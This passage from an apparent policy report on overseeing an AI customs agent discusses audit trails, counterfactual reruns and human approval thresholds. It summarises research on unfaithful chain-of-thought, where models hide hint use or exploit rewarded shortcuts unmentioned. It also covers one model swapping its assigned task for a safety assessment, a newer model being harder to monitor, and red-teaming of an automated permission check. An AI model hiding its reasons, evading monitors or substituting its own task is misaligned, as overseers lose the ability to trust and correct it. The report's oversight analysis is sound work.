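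Britain's benefits department already samples claims at random every year, and Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. But sampling protects skills only if it continues after the agent has done well, which is when a finance ministry will be most tempted to cut it. Sampling also can't keep enough staff to replace the agent in an emergency.

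The office must then choose how widely to share the work. Six full-time auditors would each handle about 3,200 cases a year and could become very good at it, but the office would lose a third of its expertise if two of them left. If 60 officers took turns, each would handle about 320 cases, so more people would know the work but might not do it as well. Rotation also makes it harder for a smuggler to bribe the right auditor. None of the skill studies shows how many cases a year are enough. The office could find out by planting known errors and comparing the detection rates of officers with different amounts of practice.

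Outside auditors can help when an agency has lost its experts. Retired officers, customs brokers and specialists from another country's customs service may still know how to classify filament. They also have less reason than the office's managers to hide bad results, unless they depend on the office or the vendor for future contracts. An auditor whom the vendor chooses and pays could have the same conflict of interest that Fujitsu had over Horizon.

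An agency with no experts of its own will also struggle to tell a careful outside auditor from a careless one. Outside auditors need practice in the work too, and fewer people outside government will get it if brokers such as UPS continue to automate.

#### Using a second AI as the auditor

A second AI could recheck all 95,000 clearances every day, while the human team rechecks 52. It would be much more likely to notice the rare box that weighs too much for its declared contents. It might also audit better than the people who remain, especially when comparing a declaration with thousands of earlier ones.

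The danger is that both systems make the same mistakes. They may rely on the same price data or misread the same tariff note, even if different companies built them. Suppose 300 of the agent's 475 daily errors come from a note that the second AI also misreads, and the second AI finds 90% of the other 175. It would report about 158 errors:

158 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 0.17%

The true rate is 0.5%. The office could discover the difference by having officers check a sample, but not by asking the second AI to check again. About 317 of the clearances that both systems passed would be wrong. If officers reworked 3,000 randomly chosen clearances from this group and recognised every error, they would expect to find about ten.

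The office could therefore have the second AI check everything and send officers some of the cases where the systems disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree. The random sample is needed because mistakes shared by both systems appear only in cases where they agree. The office will be tempted to skip it, since reviewing disagreements finds more errors per hour of work.

An officer who disagrees with both systems may be wrong, so the office should settle important disagreements with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the file. A laboratory can test what the filament is made of, a formal ruling can determine its tariff code, and an inspector can open the box.

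## Can a record of the agent's reasoning show why it cleared a transaction?

Inspecting goods can show that a clearance was wrong, but not why the agent cleared them. For that, the office needs a record of the decision. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an agency can store this text as a reasoning record. The text may not explain the decision, even though it looks like an official's note on a file.

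Suppose the box of weapon parts that reached the invented customs office came with an invoice for ten spools of filament. Ten spools would weigh about 13 kg with packaging, but the box weighs 19 kg. An auditor may want to know three things:

- What did the agent do? It looked up the price, the weight and the shipper's history, and gave the box a risk score of 66.
- What did it write as its reasons? It wrote that the price was normal and that the shipper had a clean history.
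- What caused the score? The clean history may really have outweighed the extra 6 kg. Or the agent may never have compared the weight with the invoice, and would have given a new shipper the same score.

Good logs can establish what the agent did, and the reasoning record shows what it wrote, but someone usually has to run an experiment to find out what caused the score.

### A model audit trail for one clearance

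An audit trail is the whole stored evidence of a decision, and the reasoning record is only one part of it. For the box, it could look like this:

| Field | What the office would store | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and documents | The declaration, invoice and scale reading, as the agent received them | A false invoice, or a document that never reached the agent |
| Model and instructions | The April version of the model and the full text of its instructions | An update that changed the scores, or an instruction the agent ignored |
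| Rules in force | That day's tariff notes, watch lists and inspection cut-off of 70 | An outdated list, or a cut-off that was too high |
| Tool calls | Each look-up, with the request and the reply | A failed search, or a check the agent skipped |
| Reasoning record | The text about the price and the shipper's history | A misread document or a misapplied rule |
| Risk score | 66 | A change in scoring, if the old model gives 74 |
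| Approver and time spent | The officer's name, the summary she saw, and 1 minute 50 seconds | A summary without the weight, or a rushed approval |
| Outcome | The release, and any later inspection or correction | A known error that nobody corrected |

The office should store what the agent received, because software often shortens long documents before passing them to the model. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on a chemistry simulator whose reports ran up to 846,800 characters. Some agents received the whole report, while others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. If the customs agent received only the first page of a packing list, an auditor who reads all ten pages will misjudge what information it had.

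Software between the model and its tools can also alter a request. The agent might ask for the weight of one shipment and get the weight of another because a connector dropped a digit from the shipment number. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) warns that investigators wrongly blame the model in such cases if the log omits what each piece of software received.

Reviewers also need the agent's full instructions to check whether it did the task it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a Claude model sometimes replaced its assigned task with a safety assessment. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader could spot the switch only by comparing that reasoning with the original instruction. An AI customs agent might judge whether filament seems harmless instead of applying the tariff note.

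*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that checks each action against a rulebook outside the model. The prototype stores the rule that applied and a hash of the rulebook, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so an investigator can confirm which version was in force. In early tests each check took under 10 milliseconds, so keeping this kind of record need not slow clearance down.

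The agency should hold its own complete copy of the trail from the start, so that it never has to rely on a vendor under suspicion for evidence, as the Post Office relied on Fujitsu. The model company should keep a working copy of each old model, because the agency usually can't. A third body, such as the national audit office, could hold the hashes so that neither side can change the files without being detected.

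The reasoning record may be the hardest field to obtain. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains why developers might withhold raw reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The paper recommends giving qualified outsiders, including governments, access to it, and some developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator. An agency that doesn't negotiate for this access may get only a summary.

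### How often does written reasoning name the real influence?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two ways a model can get from a question to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the information in the question shapes the written steps, which determine the answer. A model can also go directly from the question to the answer, and the written steps may then look sensible even though they didn't affect the answer.

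The best-known test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and information the model should not have had. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not evidence of an honest one.

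The Anthropic researchers also trained a model with rewards for exploiting hints. The model learned to use the hints but mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A developer that trains an AI agent on past customs clearances could similarly teach it a shortcut that it rarely mentions.

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training methods predicted this rate better than its size did. The percentages are approximate, because three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

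Young also compared the raw reasoning with the final answers. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An agency that stores only the explanation in the final answer could therefore lose much of the useful evidence.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested four models on a choice much like whether to inspect a shipment. The models had to decide whether to launch a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first, and briefly explain why. Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in selected cases. When inspection became free, the models nearly always switched to inspecting and nearly always mentioned the cost. When the prompt described the evidence as a report to search for instead of scattered records, 48–80% of the decisions changed, but only 20–68% of the explanations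 mentioned the difference.

The models also cited factors that had little effect on their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a higher probability of problems in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so these figures show what can sway a decision, but not how often it does.

Explanations are still useful on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked five other AI models to predict how 18 leading models would answer a slightly different question, such as one about a heart patient of another age. Reading a model's explanation of its original answer closed 11–37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy and a perfect score. But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

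Newer models may be harder to check this way. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It is also better at controlling what it writes. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

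This trend matters because a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, according to earlier research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). If a model can classify filament without writing anything down, its written steps may only comment on a choice it has already made.

Most of these tests used exam questions or invented scenarios, so their percentages may not apply to customs. The office could run its own version by adding a line such as "head office has pre-approved this shipper" to some test declarations, seeing whether the scores fall, and counting how often the reasoning mentions the line.

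### What an incomplete record still proves

A reasoning record can reveal mistakes even if it omits the real cause of a decision. If the agent wrote that a box weighed 13 kg, an auditor can check this against the scale reading. *BLADE* (2026), a method for tracing failures in groups of agents, includes similar checks, such as whether an agent used figures from the wrong period or treated an unverified claim as fact. None of these checks requires knowing how the model works internally.

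It is harder to draw a conclusion from what the record leaves out. Suppose an improper influence, such as the fake line about head office, affects 10% of an agent's clearances. Suppose also that the agent mentions the influence in 25% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. An auditor who reads a record without any mention of it can calculate how likely it is that the influence was there anyway:

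(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Reading the record has lowered the probability only from 10% to 7.7%. If the agent mentioned the influence 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 1.1%, and a clean record would be fairly reassuring. The office therefore can't know how much a clean record should reassure it until it has tested how often its model mentions such influences.

### Rerunning a case with one input changed

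An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it. For the box, the test would have four steps:

1. Load the model, instructions and tool replies from the day of the decision.
2. Run the original file 30 times, because a model may respond differently to the same input.
3. Change one fact and run the file 30 more times.
4. Make an irrelevant change of about the same length, as a control.

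The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the file | Runs that scored below the cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 30 |
| Without the shipper's history | 27 of 30 |
| With a note that the box is 6 kg too heavy | 3 of 30 |
| With a note about the colour of the box | 28 of 30 |

The agent wrote that the shipper's clean history was a reason for the low score, but it gives nearly the same scores without the history. This doesn't prove that the history was irrelevant, since the normal price alone might have been enough for a low score. The agent reacts strongly when someone points out the weight, so it probably didn't compare the two weights itself. The developer could fix that by adding a calculation that compares them.

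In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. In one example, Google's Gemma model misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had misled the model. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help other AI systems predict which changes would affect the model's answer.

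A complete investigation cost about $1–2. At that price, investigating the 52 clearances the office already audits each day would cost $52–104, though long customs files would probably cost more. Investigating all 95,000 would cost at least $95,000 a day.

Models sometimes react to an edit regardless of its content, so testing their stated reasons requires a control edit. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) asked models which candidate answer they had ruled out and what fact its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact. In other cases, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. An irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile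 the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned, which was the study's clearest result.

Removing information can also expose a shortcut that no one suspected. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether immune receptors would bind to a target, using results from five biology tools. The model scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed database identifiers from the tool results, the score fell to 0.50, but removing the target's sequence made no difference. The model had therefore relied on the identifiers rather than on biology. The study covers one model and one task, but an AI customs agent could also learn that certain reference numbers usually belong to shipments that officers released.

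### Tracing several causes at once

Rerunning gets more complicated when several parties contributed to an error. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for such cases. Each person or agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals the record so that anyone can detect later changes. After a harmful outcome, the system discards commands whose effects never reached that outcome. It then searches for the smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, and reruns events to confirm the result. It also checks whether each party broke a duty registered in advance.

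Each cause gets a grade:

1 ÷ (number of actions to change + number of other actions to hold fixed)

Reversing either the higher cut-off or the model update would have sent the box to inspection, so each gets the highest grade, 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If either change alone had been enough to let the box through, an investigator would have to reverse both, and each would get 1 ÷ 2. The grades don't have to add up to 1, so Audita avoids dividing responsibility into shares, as Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem does. This would work only if the office recorded changes to its settings as signed messages.

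Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models that solved school maths problems together. Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge that read the log. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the AI judges assigned blame every time, even though "none" was an allowed answer. Forged log entries had no effect on the verdict when the signatures were in place, but when the researchers removed the signatures, they could use forgeries to frame an innocent party in all 450 trials.

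These are good results, but the accidents were simulated, and Du and Chen built the accident benchmark themselves. Exact reruns also need a model that the investigator can freeze and run under controlled conditions. With a commercial model that runs on its maker's servers, investigators get only statistical evidence. On old logs that couldn't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41–51% for the AI judges. Audita also can't account for anything outside the record, such as a manager telling officers in person to hurry up.

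### Records of actions without a way to stop or reverse them

An agency may know exactly what its agent did and still be unable to put it right. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. They recorded which controls each document clearly described:

| Control | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
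| Monitoring or a trace of its actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge it | 1 |

Many more documents mentioned these controls vaguely, including 40 that referred to a checkpoint without making clear when it happened or what it covered. One researcher did the main coding, the sample was not random, and the systems may have controls their makers haven't published. Research papers also have less reason than government manuals to describe an appeals process. The audit therefore can't show how many agents lack these controls, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't assume a product with detailed logs also has a way to stop or reverse an action.

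For customs, the two most useful controls would be a hold before release and a way to recall goods afterwards, because even a perfect log of a shipment's journey can't recover weapon parts that have already been released.

### What the law and standards require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule. Because the Act requires logs of events, an agency could probably comply without storing any of the agent's reasoning.

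Du and Chen describe this obligation as already in force, but the EU has postponed it along with other high-risk duties, and it probably won't apply to customs clearance. Six months would also be too short for much customs work, since US customs can correct duty for longer and pursue fraud for years. An agency should keep the trail for at least as long as it can correct the clearance or recover the money.

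American rules are less developed. According to Joshi and colleagues, bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agentic AI but still holds banks responsible for governing such systems. Security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have called for a lasting record of what an agent did and on whose authority.

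The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. In a draft paper from February 2026, it asks how an agent can prove its authority, link that authority to a person and produce records that others can verify. NIST plans to begin with agents inside organisations, according to an article in Stuff. That would cover the customs office's own agent but not necessarily a broker's agent that sends declarations to the office. A Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would require agents that act for users to keep real-time records and would direct NIST to find or develop technical standards for them.

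The article also points out that each organisation's records can be accurate but not linked to the others'. If an importer tells the broker's agent to prepare a declaration but not file it, and the agent files it anyway, customs will see only a valid login, because the importer's instruction stays on the broker's system. The article proposes a reference number that stays with the task through every system, together with a signed statement of what the user authorised. Customs could then check the statement before accepting the declaration.

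### Privacy, secrets and logs that nobody reads

A full audit trail can contain a claimant's medical history, an importer's prices and a minute-by-minute record of an officer's work. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each group only the part it needs, with the parts linked by a shared case number. For example, a claimant could see the facts and rules behind a decision, while an auditor could also see the tool calls. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues logs the names of data fields without their values. This protects privacy, but an investigator would learn only that the agent had a weight, not that the weight was 19 kg.

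Secrecy causes a similar problem. The company that made the model may not want to share the raw reasoning, and the customs office doesn't want smugglers to learn that inspections start at a score of 70. The office can give an independent auditor full access under a duty of confidentiality and send traders a shorter explanation.

Storing the trails is manageable for a government agency. If each took up one megabyte, the office would add 95 gigabytes a day, or about 35 terabytes a year. Reading the reasoning records is much harder. At eight minutes each, reading all 95,000 produced each day would take about 12,700 hours, the work of nearly 1,600 full-time officers. Reading the 52 in the daily audit sample would take one officer about seven hours.

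Software can search the rest, and some of the most useful searches don't depend on the agent's reasoning. A simple program that listed every release in which the box weighed at least 20% more than the invoice implied would have found the weapon parts. But someone has to run the program and act on its results. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

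## When should a human have to approve, and does approval catch errors?

Required human approval is meant to prevent wrong clearances, whereas an audit trail helps investigators after one has happened. Most proposals set an approval threshold, a value or risk level above which a named human must approve a transaction before it clears. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how many errors reviewers catch.

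### When does a review pay for itself?

A review is worth paying for if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

probability of an error × loss from the error × detection rate > cost of the review

Suppose the agent in the invented customs office is wrong 0.5% of the time, officers catch 60% of its errors, and a review costs $15, including the cost of delay to the trader. The two sides are equal when the loss is

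$15 ÷ (0.005 × 0.60) = $5,000

Officers have to review about 333 clearances to catch one error, and those reviews cost $5,000. The average wrong clearance loses $60 in duty, so the office would waste money if it reviewed clearances just to recover that duty.

The $5,000 is the loss from a wrong clearance, which can be very different from the value of the goods. Clearing a $5,000 shipment of filament under the wrong code might lose the treasury $60, while clearing a $200 box of weapon parts could lead to someone's death.

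If officers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to $15,000:

$15 ÷ (0.005 × 0.20) = $15,000

A manager who follows the formula mechanically will therefore respond to poor reviewers by reviewing less. For example, reviewing a clearance for a type of error that would cost $10,000 might prevent an expected loss of $10 if officers catch 20% of errors, and $30 if they catch 60%. At the lower rate, the $15 review loses money. But the office could spend $30 on each review and still break even if this raised detection back to 60%. It should find out why officers miss errors before it raises the threshold.

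The other numbers in the formula also vary from case to case. If the agent is wrong about 5% of shipments from new suppliers, reviewing them is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $500. If customs can usually recover 80% of unpaid duty later, it should count only the other 20% as a loss. If officers wrongly stop 1% of correct clearances, and each mistake costs a trader $200, this adds about $2 to the cost of every review and raises the threshold to about $5,700.

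Staff numbers limit how many files the office can review. The officer who approved the weapon parts had three minutes. If the office allows six minutes per file, 5,000 reviews a day take 500 hours, or about 71 people working seven hours each. Reviewing 20,000 would take about 286 people. If the office lowered the threshold so that 20,000 files needed review but hired no one, the 71 officers would have about 90 seconds for each file. If their detection rate then fell from 60% to below 15%, they would catch fewer errors than they did with 5,000 files, even if the additional files were just as risky.

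### Why is a value threshold not enough?

A value threshold is easy to write into a rule and to check, but it misses several kinds of wrong clearance. Some harms can't be measured in money, so the office has to decide separately which of them always need a person's approval. Small losses can also add up. The office's 173,000 wrong clearances a year cost it more than $10 million, although hardly any would reach a $5,000 threshold. The office would do better to find the pattern behind those errors and fix the agent than to have officers approve each shipment.

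Traders can also avoid the threshold. An importer who knows that officers review shipments worth $5,000 or more can send $12,000 of goods in three $4,000 parcels. Customs could add up each importer's shipments over a month, but a smuggler might use several companies. Customs also relies on the trader to declare the value, so an importer who understates it to save duty may avoid the review.

If the threshold is based on risk instead, and the agent calculates that risk, officers never see the cases that the agent confidently but wrongly scores as low-risk. The office's agent gave the box of weapon parts a score of 66, just high enough for an officer to see a summary. If it had scored the box 40, it would have released the box without an officer's review.

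Companies face the same problem when they let agents handle money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can combine controls that companies used to keep separate. The customs office could keep its controls separate by using another program, which the agent can't change, to choose cases for review from the original data, including the scale reading.

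The office can choose among several triggers for human approval, each with its own weakness.

| Trigger | Example at the customs office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value | More than $5,000 of duty at stake | Traders can split or undervalue shipments |
| Legal effect | Goods that need an import licence | A false description hides the need for a licence |
| Novelty | A new supplier, or a box too heavy for its contents | A patient smuggler can build up an ordinary history |
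| Irreversibility | Goods that customs could not get back after release | A loose definition covers almost every shipment |
| Random selection | One declaration in every 1,000 | It will usually miss any particular shipment |

Random selection catches few errors for the effort, but traders and the agent can't predict it. If a smuggler sends 100 boxes, there is about a 10% chance that an officer will check at least one. Random selection also gives officers some cases that nothing else would have flagged.

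Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), issued by IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. The framework's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending messages. A benefits office that took this literally would have to approve every payment by hand. To avoid that, it would need to require approval only for payments above a minimum amount or with some other sign of risk.

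US federal agencies sort their AI systems by effect. According to Caputo, they have reported 3,611 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. These labels help an agency decide which systems need more safeguards, but not which of the 100,000 declarations that arrive each day a person should read.

An agency can also approve limits in advance instead of approving individual transactions. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its payroll with an agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum size of the bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. A benefits office could similarly cap each day's payments. The cap would stop an agent from paying out ten times the usual amount, but it wouldn't stop a wrong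 payment of $400.

### Do reviewers catch the agent's errors?

Governments relied on human approval well before AI agents arrived. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally could not do what the policies expected of them, and that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, similarly complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

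The main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In a German experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who chose the right category in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct but in only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions, falling from 80% to 20%.

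Civil servants may be more sceptical. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, also published in 2023, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, which may have made them wary. The result also doesn't show that they would catch errors, because people can trust an algorithm and a human expert equally and still trust both too much.

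Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading an invoice is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the effect might be smaller in customs. But if 0.5% of clearances are wrong, an officer would encounter an average of one error in every 200 files, which is 20 hours of work at six minutes per file.

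#### What happens when people approve an agent's actions all day

Some recent evidence on how people approve an AI agent's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That number alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Even a perfect reviewer at the customs office would approve 99.5% of the agent's clearances. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, an outside research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected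 the command.

They also did worse as the session went on. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An officer at the customs office would reach 50 reviews after five hours. If officers performed as the testers did, with a $15 review and a 0.5% error rate, reviews would pay only for these losses:

| Detection rate | Loss at which a review pays |
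|---|---|
| 17%, early in a session | About $18,000 |
| 13.6%, on average | About $22,000 |
| 5%, after 50 or more requests | $60,000 |

Customs officers might do much better than the testers, who were working on an artificial project where a mistake would harm nobody. The requests also interrupted the testers' work, whereas reviewing is the customs officer's work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, a 13.6% detection rate for clearly dangerous commands is low enough that no agency should assume its own rate is 60% without measuring it.

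Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Having both review every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human review would have added very little. People might add more if they saw fewer cases and had information that the automated check lacked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which method to use, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

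People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them something that needs thought. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error. Still, they suggest that expert approval might be more useful for a change in how the agent treats all filament than for each filament shipment.

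Many users also stop reviewing individual actions. Sixty-two per cent have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a long programming task, where there is time to notice a problem, but it works poorly for customs releases, which are over in seconds.

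### Can an agency make approval work better?

Several changes could raise the detection rate, although the evidence for them is uneven and little of it comes from government offices.

#### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

An officer who reads the agent's recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. The office could instead show the original documents, have the officer record a decision, and only then reveal the agent's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice on changing a meal's ingredients. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an agency should expect complaints.

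This method takes longer but can still be worth using. If it doubled the cost of a review to $30 and raised the detection rate from 20% to 60%, the formula's threshold would fall from $15,000 to $10,000. The office would also have to mix some random cases into the queue, because otherwise officers would know that the agent or another program had flagged every file they received as suspicious.

#### Planting test cases

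Airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag, then tell the screener it was a test. The customs office could also add test declarations, like those for its auditors, to the approval queue. It would need to ensure that approving a test could never release goods, just as the dangerous command in the Claude Code study never ran.

If one in every 100 reviews were a test, the office would get 50 results a day, or about 1,000 in a month of 20 working days. It could then measure a 60% detection rate to within about 3 percentage points and learn quickly whether its review process works. But each of the 71 officers would see only about 14 tests a month, and their individual results could be off by about 26 points, so the office shouldn't punish an officer for one bad month.

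Tests may also help people notice real errors, because people then see errors more often. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But if every planted box is 6 kg too heavy, officers will learn to check the weight and may overlook a false country of origin.

#### Asking for written reasons

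For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Some indirect evidence supports this. In a flight-simulation experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people relied less on faulty automation when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

An officer who reviews 70 files a day will soon have a standard sentence to paste into the box, so the form should require facts the officer has to look up. For the weapon parts, it could require the weight implied by the invoice and the weight on the scale. The officer would have had to write down 13 kg and 19 kg, and would probably have asked why they differed.

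#### Watching override rates and review times

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers reject or change, because a low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. It also recommends tracking how long reviews take, because short reviews may mean that reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much. Finally, it suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions are very different from everyone else's.

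These measures are cheap, since the audit trail already contains them, but they are easy to misread. Suppose 2% of the 5,000 files that officers review each day are wrong, which makes 100 errors. Compare two ways of reaching the same override rate:

| | Careful officers | Officers who stop files at random |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments stopped | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Errors caught | 60 | About 1 |
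| Detection rate | 60% | About 1% |

An agency can tell the two groups apart only by planting test cases or having the same files checked independently. A target for the override rate would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by stopping honest traders. Review times are also limited evidence. An officer who approves a ten-page file in eight seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, but one who takes six minutes may have spent five of them on something else.

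Overrides are more useful when the office looks for patterns in them. Maik Taro Wehmeyer runs Taktile, a company that sells software for automating financial decisions. He told Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, that reviewers' corrections can reveal which types of case an agent keeps getting wrong. If officers keep correcting the tariff code for filament, the office should fix how the agent reads the note.

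#### Putting an automated check first

Software could check every clearance and send a person only the ones it blocks. Anthropic's system works roughly this way. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with invented dangerous actions, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

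Such a check lets officers spend their time on fewer, more suspicious files. It also changes what the approval threshold controls, because the agency now relies on a second program to select the files officers see. As with a second AI auditor, officers would still have to check a random sample of the cases that both systems passed.

### What do Canada, the European Union and Singapore require?

Canada has one of the clearest rules on when a human must decide. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* divides systems into four levels, from little impact at Level I to very high impact at Level IV. The 2023 version allows systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must be involved at specific points and make the final decision.

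A federal department works out the level by filling in a questionnaire, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the system's design and data, the interests it affects, how long its decisions last, and how easy they are to reverse. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score.

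This deduction can decide whether a person has to be involved. Suppose a customs agent scores 90 points for risk:

90 ÷ 169 ≈ 53%, which is Level III

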